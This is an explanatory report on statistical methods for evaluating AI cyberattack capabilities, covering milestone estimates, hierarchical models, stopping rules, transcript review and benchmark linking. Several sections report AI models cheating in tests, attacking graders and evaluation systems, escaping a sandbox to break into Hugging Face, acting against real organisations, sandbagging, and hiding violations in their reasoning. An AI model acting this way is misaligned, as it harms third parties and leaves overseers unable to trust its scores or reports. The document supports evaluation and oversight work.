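Constant hazard is a reasonable first guess for a long task made of similar steps, but it has little support across a mixed suite of cyber tasks. An evaluator could test this by building networks with four, eight and sixteen similar segments. If a model succeeds on 80% of runs with four segments, it should succeed on 64% with eight and 41% with sixteen if the hazard is constant. Until someone runs such a test, evaluators should measure high reliability directly on short tasks rather than calculate it from a 50% horizon.

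### Attacks as chains of steps

The same reasoning applies to an attack divided into steps. If each of 32 steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds in 52% of runs (0.98^32). Raising the success rate per step to 99% raises the rate for the whole attack to 72%. To complete 99% of attacks, the model would have to succeed at 99.97% of the steps.

A small improvement per step can turn a model that rarely finishes a long task into one that often does, which makes progress look sudden. But this per-step account leaves out recovery from errors. Kwa and colleagues judged from transcripts of failed runs that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

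Suppose the model can recover from a share r of its failed steps and try them again as often as necessary. The chance of eventually getting past a step is:

P(past the step) = p / (1 − (1 − p) × r)

With p at 98% and r at 90%, the model completes all 32 steps in 94% of runs, compared with 52% without recovery. A model that fails one step in five but recovers from 90% of its failures finishes 45% of runs, compared with less than 0.1% without recovery. A test of separate steps would rate this model far below one that gets 98% of steps right and never recovers, although the two complete nearly the same share of attacks. However, recovery uses tokens, and each failed action in a monitored network may alert the defenders.

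Failures can also share a cause. If a model doesn't know how to handle a certain type of login system, it will fail at every step that involves one. If one cause accounts for all the failures, a model with 98% success at each of 32 steps completes 98% of attacks. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it completes only 36%. The evaluator can't tell from step success rates alone where the true figure lies between these limits, so some complete runs are also needed.

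### Starting runs partway through an attack

When complete successes are very rare, an evaluator may see none in any affordable number of runs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this with the milestone method. They divided a task into ordered stages, started the model several times at the beginning of each, and multiplied the success rates:

P(whole task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

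If an attack has four stages and each succeeds 30% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in about 0.8% of runs. An evaluator who makes 400 complete runs can expect about three successes, and the standard error of the estimated success rate is 55% of its value. If the evaluator instead makes 100 runs from the start of each stage and multiplies the four success rates, the standard error falls to 31%, and each run covers only part of the attack.

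*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method against direct runs on ten short tasks. Each task had two to eight stages, such as fixing a program and using its output in a calculation. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each stage.

When a complete run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were all too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. In a scavenger hunt through a set of folders, the model succeeded in 79% of complete runs, but the estimate was 39%. On the hardest task, it succeeded in 3% of complete runs, and the estimate was 0.1%.

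The estimates were too low because the models found other ways to the answer, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose stages follow from each other, which should favour the method. The models are long outdated and the tasks were not cyberattacks, but this underestimation should be greater in a network with many possible routes. Milestones based on access would reduce it, provided the evaluator also does some complete runs to check whether models skip milestones.

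The starting point of each stage also matters. Phuong and colleagues began each stage from a solution written by a person, which may be tidier than anything the model would produce. Højmark and colleagues instead began from one of the model's own successful runs of the previous stage, chosen at random. They kept the full record of that run and the number of messages the model had left. To do the same on a simulated network, an evaluator would need to save the state of the machines, the model's notes and its remaining token budget.

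### Expert help at stuck points

The milestone method gives an estimate of zero if the model fails any one stage on every attempt. For such tasks, Phuong and colleagues had the model propose several possible actions at each step and ranked them by the probability the model assigned them. An expert then chose the highest-ranked action that would make progress. Choosing the action in position i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1 / (i × (i + 1)).

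Even if the expert always accepts the model's first choice, each step halves the estimate. A model that needs no help on a 20-step task would therefore get an estimated success rate of about one in a million. In Højmark and colleagues' test, the model completed a simple doubling exercise in 96% of direct runs, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%. Across the ten tasks, the estimates had little relation to the true success rates.

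Expert help is still useful for diagnosis. If a model finishes an attack after one hint, the evaluator knows which step stopped it and that it could do the rest. Evaluators should report the number of hints and the position and content of each, without converting them into a probability. Repeating the run with the same hint would show whether the model can reliably continue from there.

### When every stage fails

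In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what such a record implies about an attacker who makes many attempts. Their answer depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure.

Suppose an attack has four stages, each attempt at a stage has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker can make 100 attempts in total across all stages. If each failure sends the attacker back to the first stage, the chance of completing all four is about one in a million. If the attacker keeps its progress after a failure, the chance is 1.8%, because any four successes among the 100 attempts are enough.

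Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the record of forty failures to calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure erased all progress and 10 if failures erased none. Attackers lose all progress when defenders detect the intrusion and remove all access. An attacker who stays unnoticed inside a network keeps the machines already taken, which is close to losing no progress.

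Both limits assume that there is no other route to the goal, that the prepared starting points are no harder than the situations a model would reach by itself, and that no hidden cause links the attempts. For example, if one missing technique blocks all the stages, a model that acquires it may pass them all at once. Evaluators should therefore apply these limits only to the model, tools and route tested.

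### Dividing the runs between tasks

An evaluator who can afford 100 runs could make ten runs on each of ten tasks or one run on each of a hundred. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates differences between tasks from chance differences between runs of the same task. With T tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = B / T + W / (T × n)

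B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. If a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the others, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

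Running the same ten tasks ten times as often barely improves the estimate. Running 100 tasks once each gives the most precise average, but the evaluator can't tell whether mixed results come from an unreliable model or from differences in task difficulty. Running 50 tasks twice each is nearly as precise and gives some information about both. Similarly, for an expensive simulated network, testing on a few copies with different routes and defences would be more informative than many runs on one copy, unless the evaluator only wants to know about that network.

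*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, presents a set of hierarchical Bayesian models for analysing such data. These models give each task its own success rate and estimate how much the rates vary across tasks. When a task has few runs, its estimate depends more on the results of the other tasks. For example, suppose the other tasks suggest a success rate of 60%, and this evidence has the same weight as ten runs. A task with two successes in two runs then gets an estimate of 8/12, or 67%, while a task with 20 successes in 20 runs gets 26/30, or 87%.

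*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared this approach with simpler ones. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest false differences between models. Resampling whole groups of results accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted as the amount of data changed. On a test of agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Contributors to HiBayES made the comparison, so independent tests would be welcome.

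A hierarchical model can't make up for missing tasks. If an AI model solves all six of the longest tasks in a suite, the estimate for a seventh depends heavily on how much the evaluator assumes tasks vary. The evaluator should repeat the analysis with a different assumption and publish both results.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually run every task the same number of times, which wastes runs on tasks whose results are already clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents AISI's alternative, an open-source program called optstop. It updates a hierarchical model as results come in and stops testing when the interval for the success rate is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, testing continues to the planned limit. The program can stop testing on a single task or a whole group of tasks.

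AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes tests in nine settings, with three types of scoring and three levels of performance. The program saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. These tests used public benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where runs are cheap and evaluators can plan many of them. AISI acknowledges that the program saves less when fewer runs are planned. After ten runs of a long attack, the uncertainty interval is often 60 points wide, so a rule that stops testing once the interval is narrow enough would rarely end the test early. A cyber evaluator would probably gain more by stopping early on narrow tasks and using the savings for long ones.

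The evaluator must choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator runs it until its first success, then reports one success divided by the number of runs. The reported rate averages 26% because some series end after only one or two runs. An evaluator can apply optstop to a finished evaluation to check whether it could have stopped earlier. Optstop can also run alongside a new evaluation and report what early stopping would have saved, without stopping any runs.

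Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing its first ten runs, and its results may look stable by then. For this reason, optstop requires more data when the estimated rate falls below 1%. A test of a safety threshold should also set a minimum number of runs based on the lowest success rate that would matter. If that rate is 5%, the evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

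## Checking that a success or failure is real

If a model succeeds once in 59 runs, the evaluator still has to check how it succeeded. It may have carried out the attack or found the answer online. The 58 failures need checking too, because a run can also fail when a test machine crashes or the model refuses the task.

### Successes that come from cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, and every model AISI checked had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Since the task is to hack something, the definition works only if the evaluator has stated clearly which systems and methods are in scope.

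The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software for answers. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence on this.

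These figures include failed attempts. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results, though it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed. So far, the attempts have mainly delayed results by requiring extra checking.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search for and count successful cheating in the center's past transcripts. On Cybench, models solved tasks by finding flags or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of runs. On an internal benchmark of known vulnerabilities, models succeeded in at least 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If a model's recorded success rate on that benchmark were 20%, cheating at that rate would account for about a quarter of its successes.

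### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can change a time horizon far more than it changes an average score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules.

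| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. METR's suite has so few very long tasks that changing a handful of failures to successes can push the estimate far beyond the length of the longest task. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

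METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four successes by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those four, so its honest success rate in this sample would have been between 30% and 70%.

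Evaluators who discard runs in which a model cheated assume that it would otherwise have succeeded as often in those runs as in the rest. This overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting those runs as failures understates its ability if it also takes shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. Evaluators can avoid the choice by closing the loophole and repeating the affected runs, which takes few resources for most narrow tasks.

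### When an unintended route should count

If a loophole in a task can't be closed, how to score a run that exploits it depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator comparing models' skill at that task should count the run as a failure, because the model did not demonstrate the skill. An evaluator testing whether a model has reached a safety threshold should ask whether a real attacker could take the same route against a real target.

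| How the model succeeded | Score for skill at the set task | Score for a safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Used an unplanned weakness in the target network | Report separately | Success, if real networks have similar weaknesses |
| Found a walkthrough of the task online | Failure | Failure, unless real attackers would have equivalent instructions |
| Crashed a server it was supposed to break into | Failure | Success only if the threshold covers disruption |
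| Attacked the grader or the evaluator's own systems | Failure | Not a success on this target, but possible evidence of dangerous capability |

The router misconfiguration in Zero Energy belongs in the first row. The last row is easy to mishandle, because a model that breaks into a well-protected grading system may have done something harder than the task itself, and recording only a failure loses that information.

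METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. That may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate among public models in METR's tests but not in AISI's. Evaluators should therefore state the rules in the task and give every model the same wording.

### Failures unrelated to ability

AISI found several kinds of false failure when it analysed 6,390 transcripts from an earlier set of cyber tests. Nine unnamed models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually submitted its refusals as answers, so it used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grading program recorded these refusals as wrong answers.

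Other models stopped partway and declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress. AISI calls these soft refusals, and they are harder to find because the transcript begins with real work.

Leaving out refusals only roughly corrects a model's score. If a model solves 28% of all attempts and refuses 30%, it solves 40% of those it engages with. But if it refuses mainly the most harmful tasks, and those are also the hardest, 40% is too high for the whole suite. Evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse if they want to measure what the model can do, but refusals are part of the result if they want to measure what a user of the public version could do.

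A scaffold that doesn't suit a model also causes failures. Three of the nine models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Each time a model sent a message without using a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the record of its work. AISI thought better prompts might increase tool use. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high.

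Time or token limits on a run can reverse a ranking. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examined why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on command-line tasks. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. That comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, where the newer model might have done worse anyway, so rerunning those tasks with more time would be a better test.

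Broken environments usually show up as the same error in every model's transcripts. If a task has a known solution, the evaluator can run it before and after each batch of tests. If the solution fails, the batch is unusable. A broken task can lead to cheating as well as a false failure. One of AISI's cyber tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model responded by repeatedly trying to cheat, once by trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. That attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage.

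### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the hardest false failure to detect, because a model that fails deliberately can produce much the same transcript as one that can't do the task. Sandbagging matters most when a test checks whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, because a low score could lead the developer to release the model with weaker safeguards.

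A model can underperform selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested, and some models can recognise this. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) had identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research history. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of being tested, although neither finding shows that a model hid an ability.

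AISI has also compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, a controlled exercise in which investigators try to identify which models are underperforming. In ordinary testing, an evaluator can check whether a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same type. The evaluator can also present the same task with and without signs that it is a test. A large difference in results would need explaining, although the change in wording might also have changed the task's difficulty.

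### Transcript review as a procedure

Evaluators find most of these errors in the transcripts, which record a model's messages, its use of tools and the tools' output. Reading all of them is rarely possible, so the first step is to choose a sample. Successes on the hardest tasks deserve a full reading, because there are few of them and the main claims depend on them. For the rest, a random sample can show how common a problem is. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects a share q of runs, the evaluator must read:

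n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

If a problem affects 2% of runs, a reviewer must read 149 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AISI acknowledged that its study of 6,390 transcripts lacked a sampling plan of this kind.

The second step is to classify what went wrong. AISI's researchers first read failed runs from ten tasks and noted what they saw, then searched for those patterns with keywords and a language model. The two searches could give different impressions because the language-model search measured the share of messages affected, while the keyword search measured the share of transcripts with at least one case. For one of the newest models, the language-model search flagged almost no messages in a subset of tasks, but the keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of transcripts. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which measure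 would be used to invalidate a run.

Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for this work. In AISI's cheating study, models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

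The third step is to check the automated classifier against human readers. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified. But people may find the obvious cases first, so a monitor can do well on them and still miss subtler ones. Human readers should also check a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. If they read 200 of 900 such runs and find no cheating, the formula for perfect records gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the share of unflagged runs with cheating, or about 16 of the 900.

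The evaluator can then correct the overall rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 12% of runs and detects 80% of real cheating. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, the true cheating rate is 12.8%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true rate is 9.3%. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases, but they are lower bounds only if misses outnumber false alarms.

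The last step is to correct the score. Suppose 200 runs yield 90 recorded successes, or 45%. Reviewers find that 10 of the successes came from cheating, 20 of the 110 failures were refusals, and another 10 failures came from broken machines. Counting cheating as failure and leaving out the 30 invalid failures gives 80 successes in 170 runs, or 47%. The correction is small only because the errors mostly cancel. The rate would be 40% if all 40 doubtful runs had been valid failures and 60% if all had been valid successes. The evaluator should publish that range or repeat the 40 runs.

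### AISI's Transect

Long runs make this procedure harder, since one transcript can fill hundreds of pages. In October 2026, AISI released an open-source program to help reviewers navigate such transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program puts everything that happened in a run on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use or when the scaffold condensed the model's record. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator defined beforehand. Each label links to the passage it came from, so a reviewer can check it.

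The Transect demonstration used an AI research task, not a cyber one. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, and 79 helper agents generated 89% of them. Transect showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the paper, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses. The final manuscript alone would not have revealed this. But Transect classifies helper agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. To look for cheating, a reviewer would need a scanner that examines the helpers' actions.

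Transect can repeat a judgement or collect judgements from several language models, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't make a label correct. For example, three models may make the same mistake about a network protocol. The evaluator's choices of judge, categories and unit of analysis can also change the findings, so Transect stores the settings for others to inspect. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) adds that AI agents analysing such data sometimes misread it or pick examples that support a misleading story.

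### Keeping the model inside the test

A result is valid only if the model attacked the intended target with the intended resources. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test they were taking. Any score based on stolen answers would have been meaningless.

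In the incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest tests, the models already had internet access, so they did not escape. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, and Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del* reports 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the models what they were forbidden to do online.

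In another case, a test environment run by Irregular was mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI reports that its model attacked a real website it appeared to mistake for part of the simulation. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases where its models had reached real systems. Such cases seem rare, but finding them required records of every run.

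By October, AISI was restricting internet access and monitoring runs live, and it had reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in August AISI aimed to have evaluators justify internet access instead of granting it by default, have monitoring block out-of-scope actions immediately, and have designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

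Live blocking introduces a new source of error. If a monitor stops an attack that is part of the task, the run looks like a failure. Evaluators should record blocked runs separately and have people check whether the model had left its task.

### What isolation costs in realism

A model tested offline may score lower than it would if an attacker used it with internet access, probably most of all on tasks that involve unfamiliar software or recent information. A stored copy of part of the web can make up for some of this loss. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved pages that OpenAI's models use in place of live sites. OpenAI says that most evaluations don't need the live internet. A saved copy also gives every model the same pages and lets the evaluator remove published solutions. But it can't reproduce a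 live service that responds to the attacker, and it goes out of date.

An evaluator could estimate how much isolation lowers performance by running harmless tasks, such as configuring obscure software, with the saved copy and again with supervised live access. The difference would apply only loosely to attacks, but using it would be better than assuming that isolation has no effect.

Evaluators also need to test whether their networks isolate the model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research systems, and that it no longer relies on sandboxes alone. Cyber evaluators have to repeat such checks as they test stronger models each year, because a newer model may escape a network that contained an earlier one.

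### Questions to ask of a published result

- What counted as cheating, how did the evaluator score it, and how many runs did it affect?
- Did people read the successful runs on the hardest tasks?
- Did they check the automated reviewer on runs it had passed as well as runs it had flagged?
- How many failures were refusals, timeouts or crashes, and did the evaluator repeat them?
- Was there evidence that the environment worked and that the task was solvable?
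- If a low score supports a claim of safety, what did the evaluator do to detect deliberate underperformance?
- What internet access did the model have, and which safeguards were off?
- Can the evaluator trace every run to a model version and configuration if someone later finds a fault?
- Did the model's developer have the right to approve the report?

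## Tracking progress when the tests keep changing

METR's time horizons put GPT-2 (2019) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026) on one scale. The harder tests that replace them may each stay useful for only a few months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that models now take only months to saturate evaluations "intended to be challenging for years".

Scores from separate tests don't form a trend by themselves, because 59% on a new test may reflect more ability than 88% on an old one. A single hard test may show that a model has improved but not by how much. On Zero Energy, for example, the jump from 0% to 100% success doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra was just good enough for that network or could have handled a much harder one.

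### Putting two tests on one scale

Item response theory, the method behind the time horizon, can also connect tests that have no human times. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest version:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the simplest form of item response theory, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) used the theory to compare game-playing programs, with video games in place of exam questions.

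To find a model's ability from its success rate p, the evaluator turns the formula round:

ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose all the tasks in an old suite are equally difficult. The scale has no natural zero, so the evaluator sets that difficulty to 0. Model A solves 50% of the tasks, so its ability is 0. Model B solves 88%, so its ability is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or 2.0.

The evaluator then builds a harder suite, and model B solves 27% of it. Since ln(0.27 / 0.73) is −1.0, the new tasks' difficulty must be 1.0 above B's ability, at 3.0. A newer model, C, solves 59% of the new tasks, so its ability is 0.4 above their difficulty, at about 3.4.

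| | Old tasks (difficulty 0) | New tasks (difficulty 3.0) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% (predicted) | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Model C | 97% (predicted) | 59% | 3.4 |

Models A and C never attempted the same tasks, but the evaluator can now compare them through B. B is 2.0 units above A, and C is 1.4 units above B. On the old suite alone, B would have scored 38 percentage points higher than A, and C only 9 points higher than B, so progress would have seemed to nearly stop.

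Shared tasks, like shared models, can link a new suite to an old one. If the new suite includes some old tasks whose difficulties are already known, any model's results on those tasks place it on the old scale. In practice, a program estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

The resulting ability is a quantity defined by the chosen formula, not a success rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that another formula could therefore give different distances between the same models.

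### When the link fails

The comparison between A and C depends on B solving some tasks and failing others in both suites. B's estimated ability would be infinite if it had solved every old task, and so would the estimated difficulty of the new tasks if it had solved none of them.

A finite number of tasks still sets a limit in one direction. If B fails all of 50 new tasks, the formula for perfect records puts its true success rate at no more than 7.1%, so the tasks are at least 2.6 units above its ability. Model C would then be at least 2.9 units ahead of B, with no upper limit on the gap. Adding more shared models doesn't help if they all score 0% or 100%.

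OpenAI's two versions of ExploitBench come close to this failure. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the original, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the version with newer flaws, equivalent to about one of the 20 tasks. Because the versions also differ in scoring and in how much models may remember, using GPT-5.6 Sol to link them would be unreliable even with more tasks.

Sampling error also accumulates. With 50 tasks in each suite, the estimate of model C's ability on the old scale would have a standard error of about 0.6, because it depends on three measured success rates. Each further suite adds a link and more error. Using several shared models per link would reduce this error.

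More shared models also protect against a different problem, which is that models have strengths and weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both leading models of spring 2026 on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult flag challenges. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

| | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench | Implied extra difficulty of ExploitBench |
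|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% | 1.2 units |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% | 0.4 units |

The last column applies the formula above, but only roughly, because CAISI scores ExploitBench by the share of checkpoints reached rather than tasks solved. An evaluator who linked the tests through GPT-5.5 alone would rate ExploitBench 0.9 units harder than one who used Mythos Preview. That difference would carry over into the estimate for every later model tested only on ExploitBench.

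CAISI publishes a cyber scale of this kind and describes the method in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method uses the formula from the example and gives all models the same scaffold and token budgets. A rise of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so one unit in the example is about 174 points, and model C leads B by about 240. The cyber fit also includes results on the older benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench, which connect recent models to earlier ones.

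### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI uses a similar method to pool results published by other organisations. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or Cyber-ECI, built from about fifteen benchmarks. They include Cybench, CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, as well as AISI's narrow tasks and two older ranges. OpenAI contributes results from its flag challenges and simulated networks, and Anthropic from a set of smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests defence. Later documentation lists 34 cyber benchmarks, though the count depends partly on how one divides them, since Epoch AI counts each of AISI's four difficulty levels separately.

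The index uses one average score per benchmark instead of results on individual tasks. Its formula therefore adds a slope, which reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A steep slope means that a small gain in capability raises scores a lot. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more capability points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, but about 35 more to make the same improvement on WeirdML, a machine-learning test.

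In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI fits the cyber benchmarks together with the general ones to estimate every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It then holds those values constant and estimates each model's cyber capability by minimising the squared differences between its predicted and actual cyber scores. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

Some benchmarks contain tasks that may be impossible, so treating 100% as the maximum would understate how close models are to the highest possible score. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI counts 65% as a perfect score. A raw score of 52% therefore becomes 80%. The index hardly changes if the maximum is set anywhere from 50% to 100%.

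The April 2026 version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were still hard enough to distinguish them.

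This is good evidence of a gap in writing exploits, the skill most of the benchmarks measure, but it doesn't show a gap in cyber ability generally. GPT-5.5's lead on CTF-Archive is a reason for caution. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked instead at the number of vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported. That number rose sharply after the release of Mythos Preview, but higher spending on looking for vulnerabilities could explain much of the rise.

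The pooled scores also come from different conditions. Some count a single attempt, while OpenAI's ranges count a success in any of 16. If every model on a benchmark gets 16 attempts, the fit mostly corrects for the advantage by estimating a lower difficulty for that benchmark. It can't correct for the advantage a developer gives its own model by using a better scaffold than its competitors' models had.

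### What a point on the index means

Only differences between models' scores are meaningful on the index. The leading models' score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises about 8 points in seven months. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 8 points would be about 1.6 doublings. That conversion is based on software tasks and may no longer hold.

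The Cyber-ECI can't replace AISI's doubling time, because its scaling makes cyber scores rise at the same overall pace as general ones. Epoch AI warns against using the index to compare long-term progress between fields. The index can show that one model jumped ahead of the cyber trend, but not whether cyber capability is growing faster than mathematical ability.

Even in a well-linked series, an apparent acceleration may be noise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the general index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their procedure usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Evaluators who see such a signal should therefore run more tests before announcing a new trend.

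When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The first model to do well on it may then appear to be a larger advance than it is, until more results allow a better estimate.

### The lag of open-weight models

Progress is easier to understand in months than in points, and one way to keep using months is to measure how far one group of models is behind another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, did this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It matched each leading open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. The lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

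GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like a closed model four months older on narrow tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. AISI considers the nearly seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can run a similarly capable model without the developer's safeguards.

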